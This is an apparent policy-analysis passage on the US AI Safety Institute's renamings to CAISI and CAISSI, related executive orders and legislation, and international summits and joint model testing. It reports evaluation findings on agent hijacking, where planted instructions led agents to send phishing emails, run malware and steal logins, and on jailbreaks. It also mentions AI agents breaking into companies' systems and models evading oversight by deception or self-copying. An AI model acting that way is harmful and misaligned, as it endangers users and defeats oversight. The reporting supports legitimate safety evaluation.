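In February the institute's staff missed the AI summit in Paris. Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported, citing anonymous sources, that the administration had cancelled their trips. Vice President JD Vance led the delegation, which included two officials from the White House science office. The administration had also scrapped plans for other officials from the Commerce and Homeland Security departments to attend, so the cancellations weren't aimed only at people working on AI safety, though they may still have been a snub to the institute.

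The institute also narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported the planned name change, citing two sources. One had seen an early draft of a press release that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

Only weeks before the announcement, the new administration's officials were planning to keep "Safety" in the name and drop "Institute", which counts against the view that the administration could not tolerate the word "safety". The report is less helpful on the duties, because several of those in the final statement were new. Either officials added them late, or "largely the same" understated the changes in the draft.

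### The statement of 3 June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). CAISI would stay inside NIST. The statement lists six duties. Most of the earlier duties in the table come from the founding announcement and the October 2024 memorandum.

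| CAISI's duty, June 2025 | Closest duty of the US AISI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Write guidelines and support standards for safety, security and testing | Continued, without "safety" |
| Make voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations for risks such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | The same, plus system autonomy and, where appropriate, civil rights | Continued, with a shorter list of risks |
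| Assess American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | None | New |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI | None | New |
| Develop and run evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies | Work with the intelligence agencies and the Defense and Energy departments | Continued |
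| Guard against burdensome foreign regulation and ensure American dominance of international standards | Coordinate with institutes in allied countries | New aim |

More of this came from Biden than the announcement suggests. Lutnick described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, which is almost exactly the role a Biden memorandum had given the institute. The emphasis on unclassified testing came from the same memorandum. The links with the military and the spy agencies were not new either. An October 2024 White House fact sheet, archived by FAS, an American science policy organisation, had already promised the institute better ways of working with them.

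Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* likewise reported that the body would keep writing guidance and testing models. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, went further and welcomed the continuation of its core mission under a new name. The claim of continuity is fair for the second duty in the table, the one most people have in mind when they talk about an AI safety institute, but it is harder to defend for the whole list.

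The biggest addition is the set of duties concerning adversaries. The US AISI's job was to find out whether a model was dangerous, whoever had made it. CAISI also has to find out whether the US is ahead of its adversaries in AI. Biden had asked his White House economic adviser to assess America's competitive advantage in AI, but Lutnick gave similar work to the people who test the models.

The US AISI was already paying some attention to commercial interests abroad. Biden also wanted the United States to lead in global AI standards, and Nextgov notes that the institute had talked to allied governments about a level playing field for companies. But Lutnick told CAISI to resist other countries' regulation and left out cooperation with their institutes.

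Several subjects disappeared:

- **System autonomy**, the only item on the 2024 list of main risks that came close to loss of control.
- **Bias, discrimination, privacy and other civil rights.** Britain had excluded bias from its own institute's work less than four months earlier.
- **Authenticating AI-generated content.** Nextgov recalls that Kelly had emphasised watermarking, which marks such content so that people can recognise it.
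- **Safety itself.** In the June statement the word appears only in the institute's old name.

The June statement does not mention loss of control under any name. The closest phrase, "covert, malicious behavior", refers to adversaries' systems, and the worry is presumably that a foreign developer or government has planted something in them. The phrase would not cover an American model that deceived its own developer. But Lutnick's department left the list of risks open-ended. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as" the three named, and if it had caught a model evading its overseers, it could call that risk demonstrable. Still, "demonstrable" favours dangers that testers can already reproduce, and much of the case for studying loss of control is that people should prepare before anyone can demonstrate it.

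Lutnick's explanation does not fit the old institute well. He said that censorship and regulations had operated "under the guise of national security", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". It is hard to see which of the institute's standards had limited anyone, since its agreements were voluntary and its guidelines were not binding. His complaint applies better to the compulsory reports, but Trump had already revoked the order that required them. In the same statement, Lutnick promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards", so he still accepted national security as a reason for having standards, even as he objected to the old ones.

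### What CAISI tested and published

CAISI's first large public evaluation closely followed its new duties. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study frontier models from China and publish the results. On 30 September 2025, CAISI released a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The testers used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

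According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more of them. The security results were worse for DeepSeek:

- **Agent hijacking:** The testers gave AI agents malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey than those built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
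- **Jailbreaking:** When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- **Political content:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

The hijacking and jailbreaking tests are useful safety work, and the US AISI could have run both without changing its remit. The difference is in how officials used the results. Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". An evaluator whose main worry was misuse might also have stressed that leading American models still answered 8% of plainly malicious requests.

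The headline finding was that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the figure behind it covers only one American model, which was on average 35% cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. A buyer comparing other pairs of models could find the opposite.

In 2024 Biden asked for tests of frontier models in general for risks to freedom of expression. The June statement omitted that request, but CAISI soon returned to the subject by measuring censorship in Chinese models under the heading of foreign influence, using American models for comparison.

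CAISI's next evaluation was calmer in tone. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and published the results in December as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*. CAISI judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on six of the eight benchmarks.

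| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

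These numbers are more favourable to the Chinese developers than CAISI's summaries. Kimi had the highest score on one mathematics benchmark. CAISI called Kimi only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics, but Kimi scored nearly 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Kimi and DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and gpt-oss was the only open-weight American model in the table. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, and Kimi beat it on seven. CAISI acknowledged that Kimi had advanced the open-weight frontier. The summary of the DeepSeek evaluation compares DeepSeek's best model with America's best and does not indicate that an American company choosing among open models might have had good reason to pick a Chinese one.

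On censorship, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. CAISI also counted downloads, as part of its new duty to track the adoption of foreign AI. A month after release, Kimi had been downloaded a tenth as many times as DeepSeek's R1 at the same stage.

Neither summary mentions tests for biological or chemical weapons risks, although Lutnick had named both in June. CAISI may have run such tests and kept the results private, which would be sensible if the details could help someone make a weapon. Neither summary mentions tests for loss of control or reports finding a backdoor.

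Under Trump's plan, CAISI was to evaluate Chinese models in public but "collaborate" with leading American developers, according to NIST's list of the centre's publications. On that list, all the evaluations of particular models published under the new name are of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Before the name change, the US AISI had published results for American models after its joint tests with Britain.

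CAISI had published only a small share of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026, so its published work doesn't show that it mostly tested Chinese models. The public record is good evidence of what the administration wanted people to read, but much weaker evidence of what the testers worked on.

The rest of CAISI's output to early 2026 was the sort of technical work NIST has always done, and most of it could have been done under the old name. The centre published a paper on the statistics of evaluating language models and another on the difficulties of monitoring AI after release. It agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI before purchase. NIST also launched an initiative to make AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, secure and able to work with other systems. Although the June statement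 did not mention cooperation with allied institutes, CAISI stayed in the international network, which published a list of good practices and open questions in measurement during the same period.

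## United States, 2026: "Super Intelligence" in the name and the White House in control

The American centre got its latest name from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026. In it, he told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order doesn't mention the centre. Most of the centre's changes in 2026 came before the order, and none of them appear in NIST's description of the centre's duties.

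### Executive Order 14434

The order covers official letters, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies can leave old regulations, contracts and grants as they are, and statutes keep the old term. Everywhere else, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the words "Artificial Intelligence", according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. There is no penalty for using the words, but Arnold & Porter's legal analysis *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that Trump posted on 8 October that the White House considered people who used them "THE ENEMY".

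Trump's official reasons are partly patriotic and partly promotional. He says that American scientists named the field seventy years ago, that today's systems do far more than those scientists imagined, and that the government should use a term that reflects this. A week earlier, he had argued more bluntly at the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won about 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

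Hindustan Times attributes the change to AI's unpopularity. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The order doesn't mention public opinion, but this explanation fits Trump's remark about sounding fake. None of the reasons concerns how the government tests AI.

Until Trump or Congress decides otherwise, "Super Intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. That covers roughly any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Trump had used the same definition in a January 2025 order, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces. AI researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for systems that far outperform people at nearly everything,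 so the centre's new name could easily mislead them about its job.

Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new legal definition reflecting what today's most advanced systems can do. The deadline fell on 28 November, but Arnold & Porter point out that the order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statute. If "SI" came to mean only the most capable systems, the centre's remit, which is written in terms of "SI systems", could shrink without anyone editing it.

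### From CAISI to CAISSI

No statute fixed the centre's name, so the order applied to it. Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". Instead, the words were rearranged so that the abbreviation gained only one letter, from CAISI to CAISSI, and the "AI" now stands for "Advancing Innovation".

The description of the centre's duties got even less attention. The table lists every difference between the U.S. Department of Commerce's June 2025 version of the introduction and six duties and the current version on the centre's NIST page. It also includes the paragraph that followed the duties in 2025.

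| Part of the text | June 2025 | Current page |
|---|---|---|
| The centre, three mentions | CAISI | CAISSI |
| The technology, nine mentions | AI | SI |
| Partner in helping industry develop voluntary standards | NIST Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organizations | NIST staff |
| Partner in ensuring American dominance of international standards | NIST Information Technology Laboratory | NIST staff |
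| Spelling | U.S. Government | U.S. government |
| Closing paragraph on the centre's place in NIST and its work with other Commerce bureaus | Present | Absent |

Everything else is identical, including the list of risks, which still omits loss of control. The fifth duty still refers to the "Department of Defense", although Trump had been calling it the Department of War in his own orders, so it looks as if somebody just replaced "AI" with "SI".

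The references to "NIST staff" let the centre work with people from any part of NIST, which makes little practical difference. NIST could have made that edit at any time after June 2025, so it may be unrelated to the new name. The closing paragraph of the press statement had promised coordination with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. That coordination was never one of the six duties, and the web page probably omits it because a web page and a press statement are different kinds of document.

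The centre therefore has a new name but no new written remit. Its work had already expanded under Trump's AI Action Plan, which by NIST's count gave it seventeen tasks, ranging from security research to analysing global competition.

The renaming of NIST's consortium, by contrast, did come with new instructions. NIST set up the AI Safety Consortium in 2024 as a group of companies, universities and other organisations that would contribute to measurement standards. It became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium in May 2026. FedScoop traces the change to a recommendation in the AI Action Plan that the group develop a measurement science to promote AI development. NIST asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting the new arrangements. The group had grown from about 200 members to about 280, and NIST invited more to join on a first-come, first-served basis.

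Most of the six new task groups would still suit a body called a safety consortium. They cover chemical and biological security, testing, evaluation science, documentation, risks and impacts, and the bias and limitations of generative tools. The inclusion of bias is surprising, since Lutnick had left it out of the centre's duties a year earlier. The new name lasted four months before Trump told agencies to stop using the words "Artificial Intelligence".

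### Two directors and a missing announcement

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which argues for a stronger centre, reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal report *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times) also cites officials who connected the two.

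His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the resignation was confirmed on 20 July. The centre has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is filling in.

The White House also interfered with what the centre told the public. In May NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. The announcement then disappeared from the website. According to the Wall Street Journal, White House officials had told the centre to take it down while they finished an executive order on frontier models. The removal did not by itself cancel the agreements, and no company is reported to have withdrawn.

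### The June order on frontier models

Trump signed that order, number 14409, on 2 June. The text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the main role in frontier testing to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They had 60 days to set up:

- **A classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities.** The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
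- **A voluntary scheme for early access.** Developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
- **A way to choose those partners.** The government and the developers select them together, partly to help defend critical infrastructure.

The order mentions NIST only as a body to consult, through the commerce secretary, and doesn't mention CAISI at all. According to the Wall Street Journal, a national security memorandum published around the same time also left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

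They had a point about cyber testing, but the order does not cover biological or chemical weapons, which remained in CAISI's remit. The NSA also gained no power to compel developers, since Trump expressly ruled out compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The bigger difference is secrecy, because a civilian centre can share its results with the public and other researchers. Analysts told the newspaper that this would probably stop if the security agencies took over.

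CAISI also had only a minor role in the year's biggest decisions about individual models. Its parent agency, the Commerce Department, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to Trump, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and the investor David Sacks. CAISI seems to have tested the technology a few days before it went offline, and Fall took part in technical meetings with Anthropic, but the evaluations apparently had little effect on the outcome.

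Transformer also compares the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. In them, the companies credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This may overstate the difference between the two, because companies might not publish what an American agency finds, especially in classified tests. But anyone judging CAISI by public results would think it had contributed very little.

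### Whether the centre stopped publishing

Soon after Trump signed the June order, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models internally. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. Three months later, his office reportedly made the request that kept new American models from British testers.

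*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article of 8 November carried by ABC News, makes the stronger claim that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". Members of Congress had begun asking in August about the missing reports.

The centre has published some work since the Wall Street Journal reported the halt. The news on its NIST page includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, after the Journal's report, so CAISI must have completed and announced the assessment later. The centre has also issued guidance on handling incidents under the name CAISSI, which it has had only since the autumn.

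The exception might mean that the halt was temporary, as the newspaper's sources described it, or that officials never meant it to cover Chinese models. The second explanation would fit CAISI's earlier practice of publishing assessments only of Chinese models. The public also lost less from the halt than it seems, because CAISI had not been publishing assessments of American models. On the available evidence, CAISI rarely published assessments after June but did not stop entirely, and it kept producing other work.

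### Reporting to the White House

The same Associated Press article reports that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to an unidentified White House office. Its sources are two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre, so the arrangement is plausible but unconfirmed.

One candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The three other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the government's personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department.

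Critics of the new reporting line worry that the White House could politicise judgements about cybersecurity and biological weapons, or soften findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of FAS told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in these institutions. Others think a centre closer to Trump would have more influence and might get more money.

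The critics have more evidence on their side. In 2026 the White House had already dismissed a director, had an announcement taken down and restricted what the centre published, and each step left the centre weaker or less visible. But the centre reported to the Commerce Department at the time, and that arrangement neither protected it nor gave it much say over Mythos and Fable. Since nobody has to listen to the centre, it might well gain from being closer to the people who decide.

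Britain's experience shows that moving an institute to the center of government can help it, at least with money and attention. The government promised its institute more funding within months of moving it to the Cabinet Office. But British ministers announced that move openly, and the institute has kept publishing its results. CAISSI's staff would answer to a White House that has not publicly acknowledged the arrangement, and there is no sign yet of extra money.

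The White House also gave the centre no obvious part in its response to AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems. Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of six technology companies on the same day as the order about "Super Intelligence". The accord calls for internal controls to monitor whether models are aligned and to prevent them from hacking systems in unintended ways. These controls are closer to addressing loss of control than anything in CAISSI's remit. But according to Arnold & Porter, the accord leaves the checking to the companies' own teams, their boards and outside auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

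### The budget compared with Britain's

CAISSI's regular budget is $10 million a year, the same as in 2024, although the models and the list of tasks have both grown. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer puts the British budget at "almost six times" CAISSI's. Despite the different ratios, the two reports mostly agree.

Transformer includes a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which brings the American total to about $15 million a year. The British institute has about £66 million, or some $86 million at $1.30 to the pound, which is 8.6 times the regular American budget and 5.7 times the total with the loan. Rounding or exchange rates account for the remaining difference. Neither comparison seems to include the extra British money announced in October. Transformer also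 reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

OpenAI has asked for CAISI to get more money and responsibilities. A developer has good reasons to prefer CAISI to the NSA, since CAISI is familiar, expert and unable to block a release. The Wall Street Journal reported that the June order could affect companies' release plans if they feared that security officials would judge a model risky and delay it. OpenAI's support is therefore evidence that CAISI's testers are competent, but not that they are demanding.

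### What H.R. 9363 would put into law

Some members of Congress are trying again to give the centre a legal basis. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, restoring the abbreviation CAISI with "Security" in place of "Standards". The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version of 22 June, still uses "Center for AI Standards and Innovation" in the new entry for the table of contents.

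The bill would change the written remit considerably more than the move to "Super Intelligence" did.

| Subject | CAISSI now | H.R. 9363, text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Evaluations under voluntary agreements | Unclassified | Classified or unclassified |
| Foreign regulation of American technology | Guard against it | Not mentioned |
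| Similar institutes abroad | Not mentioned | May cooperate, except with those in adversary countries |
| Publishing evaluations | Not mentioned | Director may publish |
| Place in White House policymaking | Coordination with the White House science office on evaluations | Seat in every interagency process on AI policy |
| Power to regulate developers | None | None, expressly excluded |
| Money | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan | Up to $20 million a year |

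The centre would also look for weaknesses such as jailbreaks, tampering and the theft of models, and study how to make systems more reliable and easier to interpret. The bill does not list loss of control among the risks. It would permit work on loss of control without requiring it, because the director could evaluate any AI system he or she considered relevant.

Transformer argues that a law would help insulate the centre from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. It would do so for at most five years, because the law would then expire. But the bill doesn't protect the director from dismissal, so the White House could remove another director as it removed Burns. Publication would be optional, so officials could still press the director to keep assessments private. The seat in White House discussions would have been more useful in 2026, when people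 without technical expertise were deciding what to do about Mythos.

The bill also protects companies. The centre would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer had given it, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer. This should encourage companies to cooperate, but if a test relied on confidential information and revealed something dangerous, a regulator might have to establish the same facts from other sources.

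The House Science Committee considered and amended the bill in the last week of June. Some members wanted to authorise an amount closer to the $100 million in a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, but House rules capped it at $20 million. Congress would still have to provide any authorised money in a spending bill.

The Obernolte and Trahan draft would have gone much further, moving the centre out of NIST but keeping it within the Commerce Department, and having it license the organisations that audit AI models. A dispute over whether to override state AI laws left it with almost no chance of passing in this Congress, so supporters have been trying to pass parts of it separately.

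There is no sign that H.R. 9363 has become law. In November the Associated Press still reported the centre's budget as $10 million, and NIST still calls it CAISSI. If Congress passed the June text, "AI" would return to the centre's name. Trump's order on vocabulary applies only as far as the law permits, so he couldn't use it to change the name back.

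## The AI summits and the international network of institutes

H.R. 9363 would let the American centre cooperate with similar bodies abroad, which the centre has already done since 2024 through an international network of institutes. The network grew out of a series of AI summits. Both the summits and the network originally had "safety" in their names. The summits dropped the word first, and the network later did the same.

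### Four summits

| Summit | Official name | Main text | Catastrophic risk in the text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration and a separate ministerial statement | "Severe risks" from weapons and from AI that evades oversight, in the ministerial statement | Declaration: ten countries and the EU. Ministerial statement: 27 countries and the EU, without China |
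| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | None | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not Britain or the United States |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration | None | More than 80 countries and organisations, including Britain, the United States and China |

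The summits' title lost the word "safety" at Seoul, before Biden and Sunak left office, so their successors were not responsible for the change. Although the title no longer mentioned safety, the Seoul ministerial statement was the most specific of these texts about catastrophic risk. Governments at Bletchley had warned of catastrophic harm in general terms and mentioned problems of control, but ministers at Seoul described models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, or escape oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Sixteen AI companies also promised at Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks and publish safety plans.

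The bigger change came in Paris, where the French hosts wanted a broader agenda that included jobs, energy use and access to AI for poorer countries. The signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to reliable information, but they did not mention weapons or loss of control.

Britain and the United States refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't go far enough on the harder questions of national security. The Americans gave no detailed explanation. The closest they came was Vance's speech at the summit, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

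Britain's explanation is plausible, because Kyle announced the institute's new name, which emphasizes national security, three days after the summit. But it may not be the whole explanation, since a government that only wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump could have said the same thing.

The document said very little about safety, and Britain said it objected partly because the text should have said more about security. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, calls it the "Paris AI Safety Statement", which wrongly suggests that the two governments that declined to sign were refusing to promise safety.

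Both governments signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, and so did China. The declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns spreading the benefits of AI. It has more signatories than any earlier text, but that is poor evidence of growing agreement about catastrophic risk, because governments are more willing to sign a text that leaves the subject out.

### How the network began

At Seoul, the leaders who signed the main declaration also issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science because they wanted their institutes to work together. The network first met six months later in San Francisco. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was not part of the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy backed the statement but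 did not join the network.

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting, and the US AISI became the network's first chair. Commercial interests played a part from the start. In NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, one stated hope was to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". Trump's officials later made a similar point about foreign regulation in harsher terms.

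In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities:

- **Research:** study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with other scientists, and share the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** work towards common best practices, possibly through joint exercises and by sharing the results of national evaluations.
- **Guidance:** develop shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results.
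- **Inclusion:** share information and tools with countries in every region and at every level of development.

The members committed to very little. They qualified all four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and wrote only that their work on testing "may include" joint exercises.

The network's mission statement was also vague, referring to "potential global risks" without naming any, such as weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control. The network's first joint research agenda was more concrete, but it dealt with synthetic content, meaning images, audio and text that AI generates. NIST's examples of the dangers are child sexual abuse material, sexual images made without consent, fraud and impersonation, none of which is a catastrophic risk.

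Governments and charities promised more than $11 million in response to the agenda. That figure seems to count only the first year of South Korea's contribution, which was to reach $7.2 million over four years. The United States promised $3.8 million of the total through USAID, its foreign aid agency, and that money also covered other AI work in the agency's partner countries. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025.

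Members agreed in a joint statement that assessments of the risks of advanced AI should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, repeated over time and reproducible. This is sensible advice about method, and it leaves each government to decide which risks matter most.

On the same day, the American government announced a taskforce to test models for national security risks, including nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats. NIST described it alongside the network's plans, but only American agencies belonged to the taskforce. When the network launched, then, its members cooperated on less sensitive subjects, and the American government kept work on the gravest risks within its own agencies.

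### The new name and what members kept

The network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, at a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego. Britain became its coordinator. The table compares the network's 2024 mission statement with the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

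| Subject | Mission statement, November 2024 | Announcement, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance AI safety through international cooperation | Advance the science of measuring and evaluating AI |
| Research | Risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Measurement and evaluation |
| Testing | Common best practices, possibly joint exercises | Rigorous and practical ways of testing |
| Guidance | Shared approaches, such as to interpreting tests | Aligning countries on best practices |
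| Inclusion | Work with countries in all regions | Not mentioned |
| Risks | "Potential global risks", and ways to reduce them | Not mentioned |
| Benefits | Wellbeing, peace, prosperity and wider access | Trust, adoption, jobs and growth |

The work on testing survived almost intact, but the members' interest in reducing risks is much harder to find in the announcement. "Safety" appears only as part of the network's old name, and "risk" doesn't appear at all. The British government also said the network was set up to measure "the capabilities of advanced AI". This account is selective, because the members had promised to help governments understand the risks and to suggest solutions.

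Ministers may simply have left things out of the press release, though, without changing the mission. There is no sign that members formally gave up inclusion, for example, and British officials still wanted to help partners develop tests.

The government attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Neither reason explains why "safety" was dropped, since faster progress in AI could equally be a reason to keep the word. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) mentions the omission in its title, but the government did not comment on it. Narayan spoke instead about trust as the foundation of progress.

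The new name describes the members' joint work better than the old one did. By the time the name changed, they had run three joint tests, and in all three they focused more on how to test a model than on whether the model was safe.

### The pilot: three institutes, one model, different scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks: school maths problems (GSM8K), reading questions that include some with no answer (SQuAD2.0), and a test across fourteen languages (MMMLU). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that the maths and reading benchmarks were probably too easy to be very informative about a modern model. The members mainly wanted to learn what happens when several institutes run the same test.

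On the maths problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, even though both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams compared their code and transcripts and found that their software extracted answers from the model's output in different ways, and that they had set different limits on the output's length. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

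On the reading test, the model scored 82.7 when the American team tested it, 77.5 when Singapore's did and 73.3 when Britain's did. The American score was higher because the team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. Such differences would matter much more in a test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, where a team that put too little effort into its instructions might conclude that a dangerous model was harmless.

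Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers gave it worked examples in English for every language, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### The multilingual exercise

The network presented the results of its next exercise in Paris in February 2025. Singapore and Japan led a strand on whether models' safeguards work in different languages, and Britain led one on cybersecurity.

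For the language strand, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Another AI model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgements.

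Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, by up to about 10 to 15%. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but they do not reveal which model was which. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

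The AI judge was a bigger problem than the translations. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, usually because it wrongly accepted an answer that contained a disclaimer. For instance, when asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model raised some legal and ethical concerns but also gave practical advice. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the human reviewers thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

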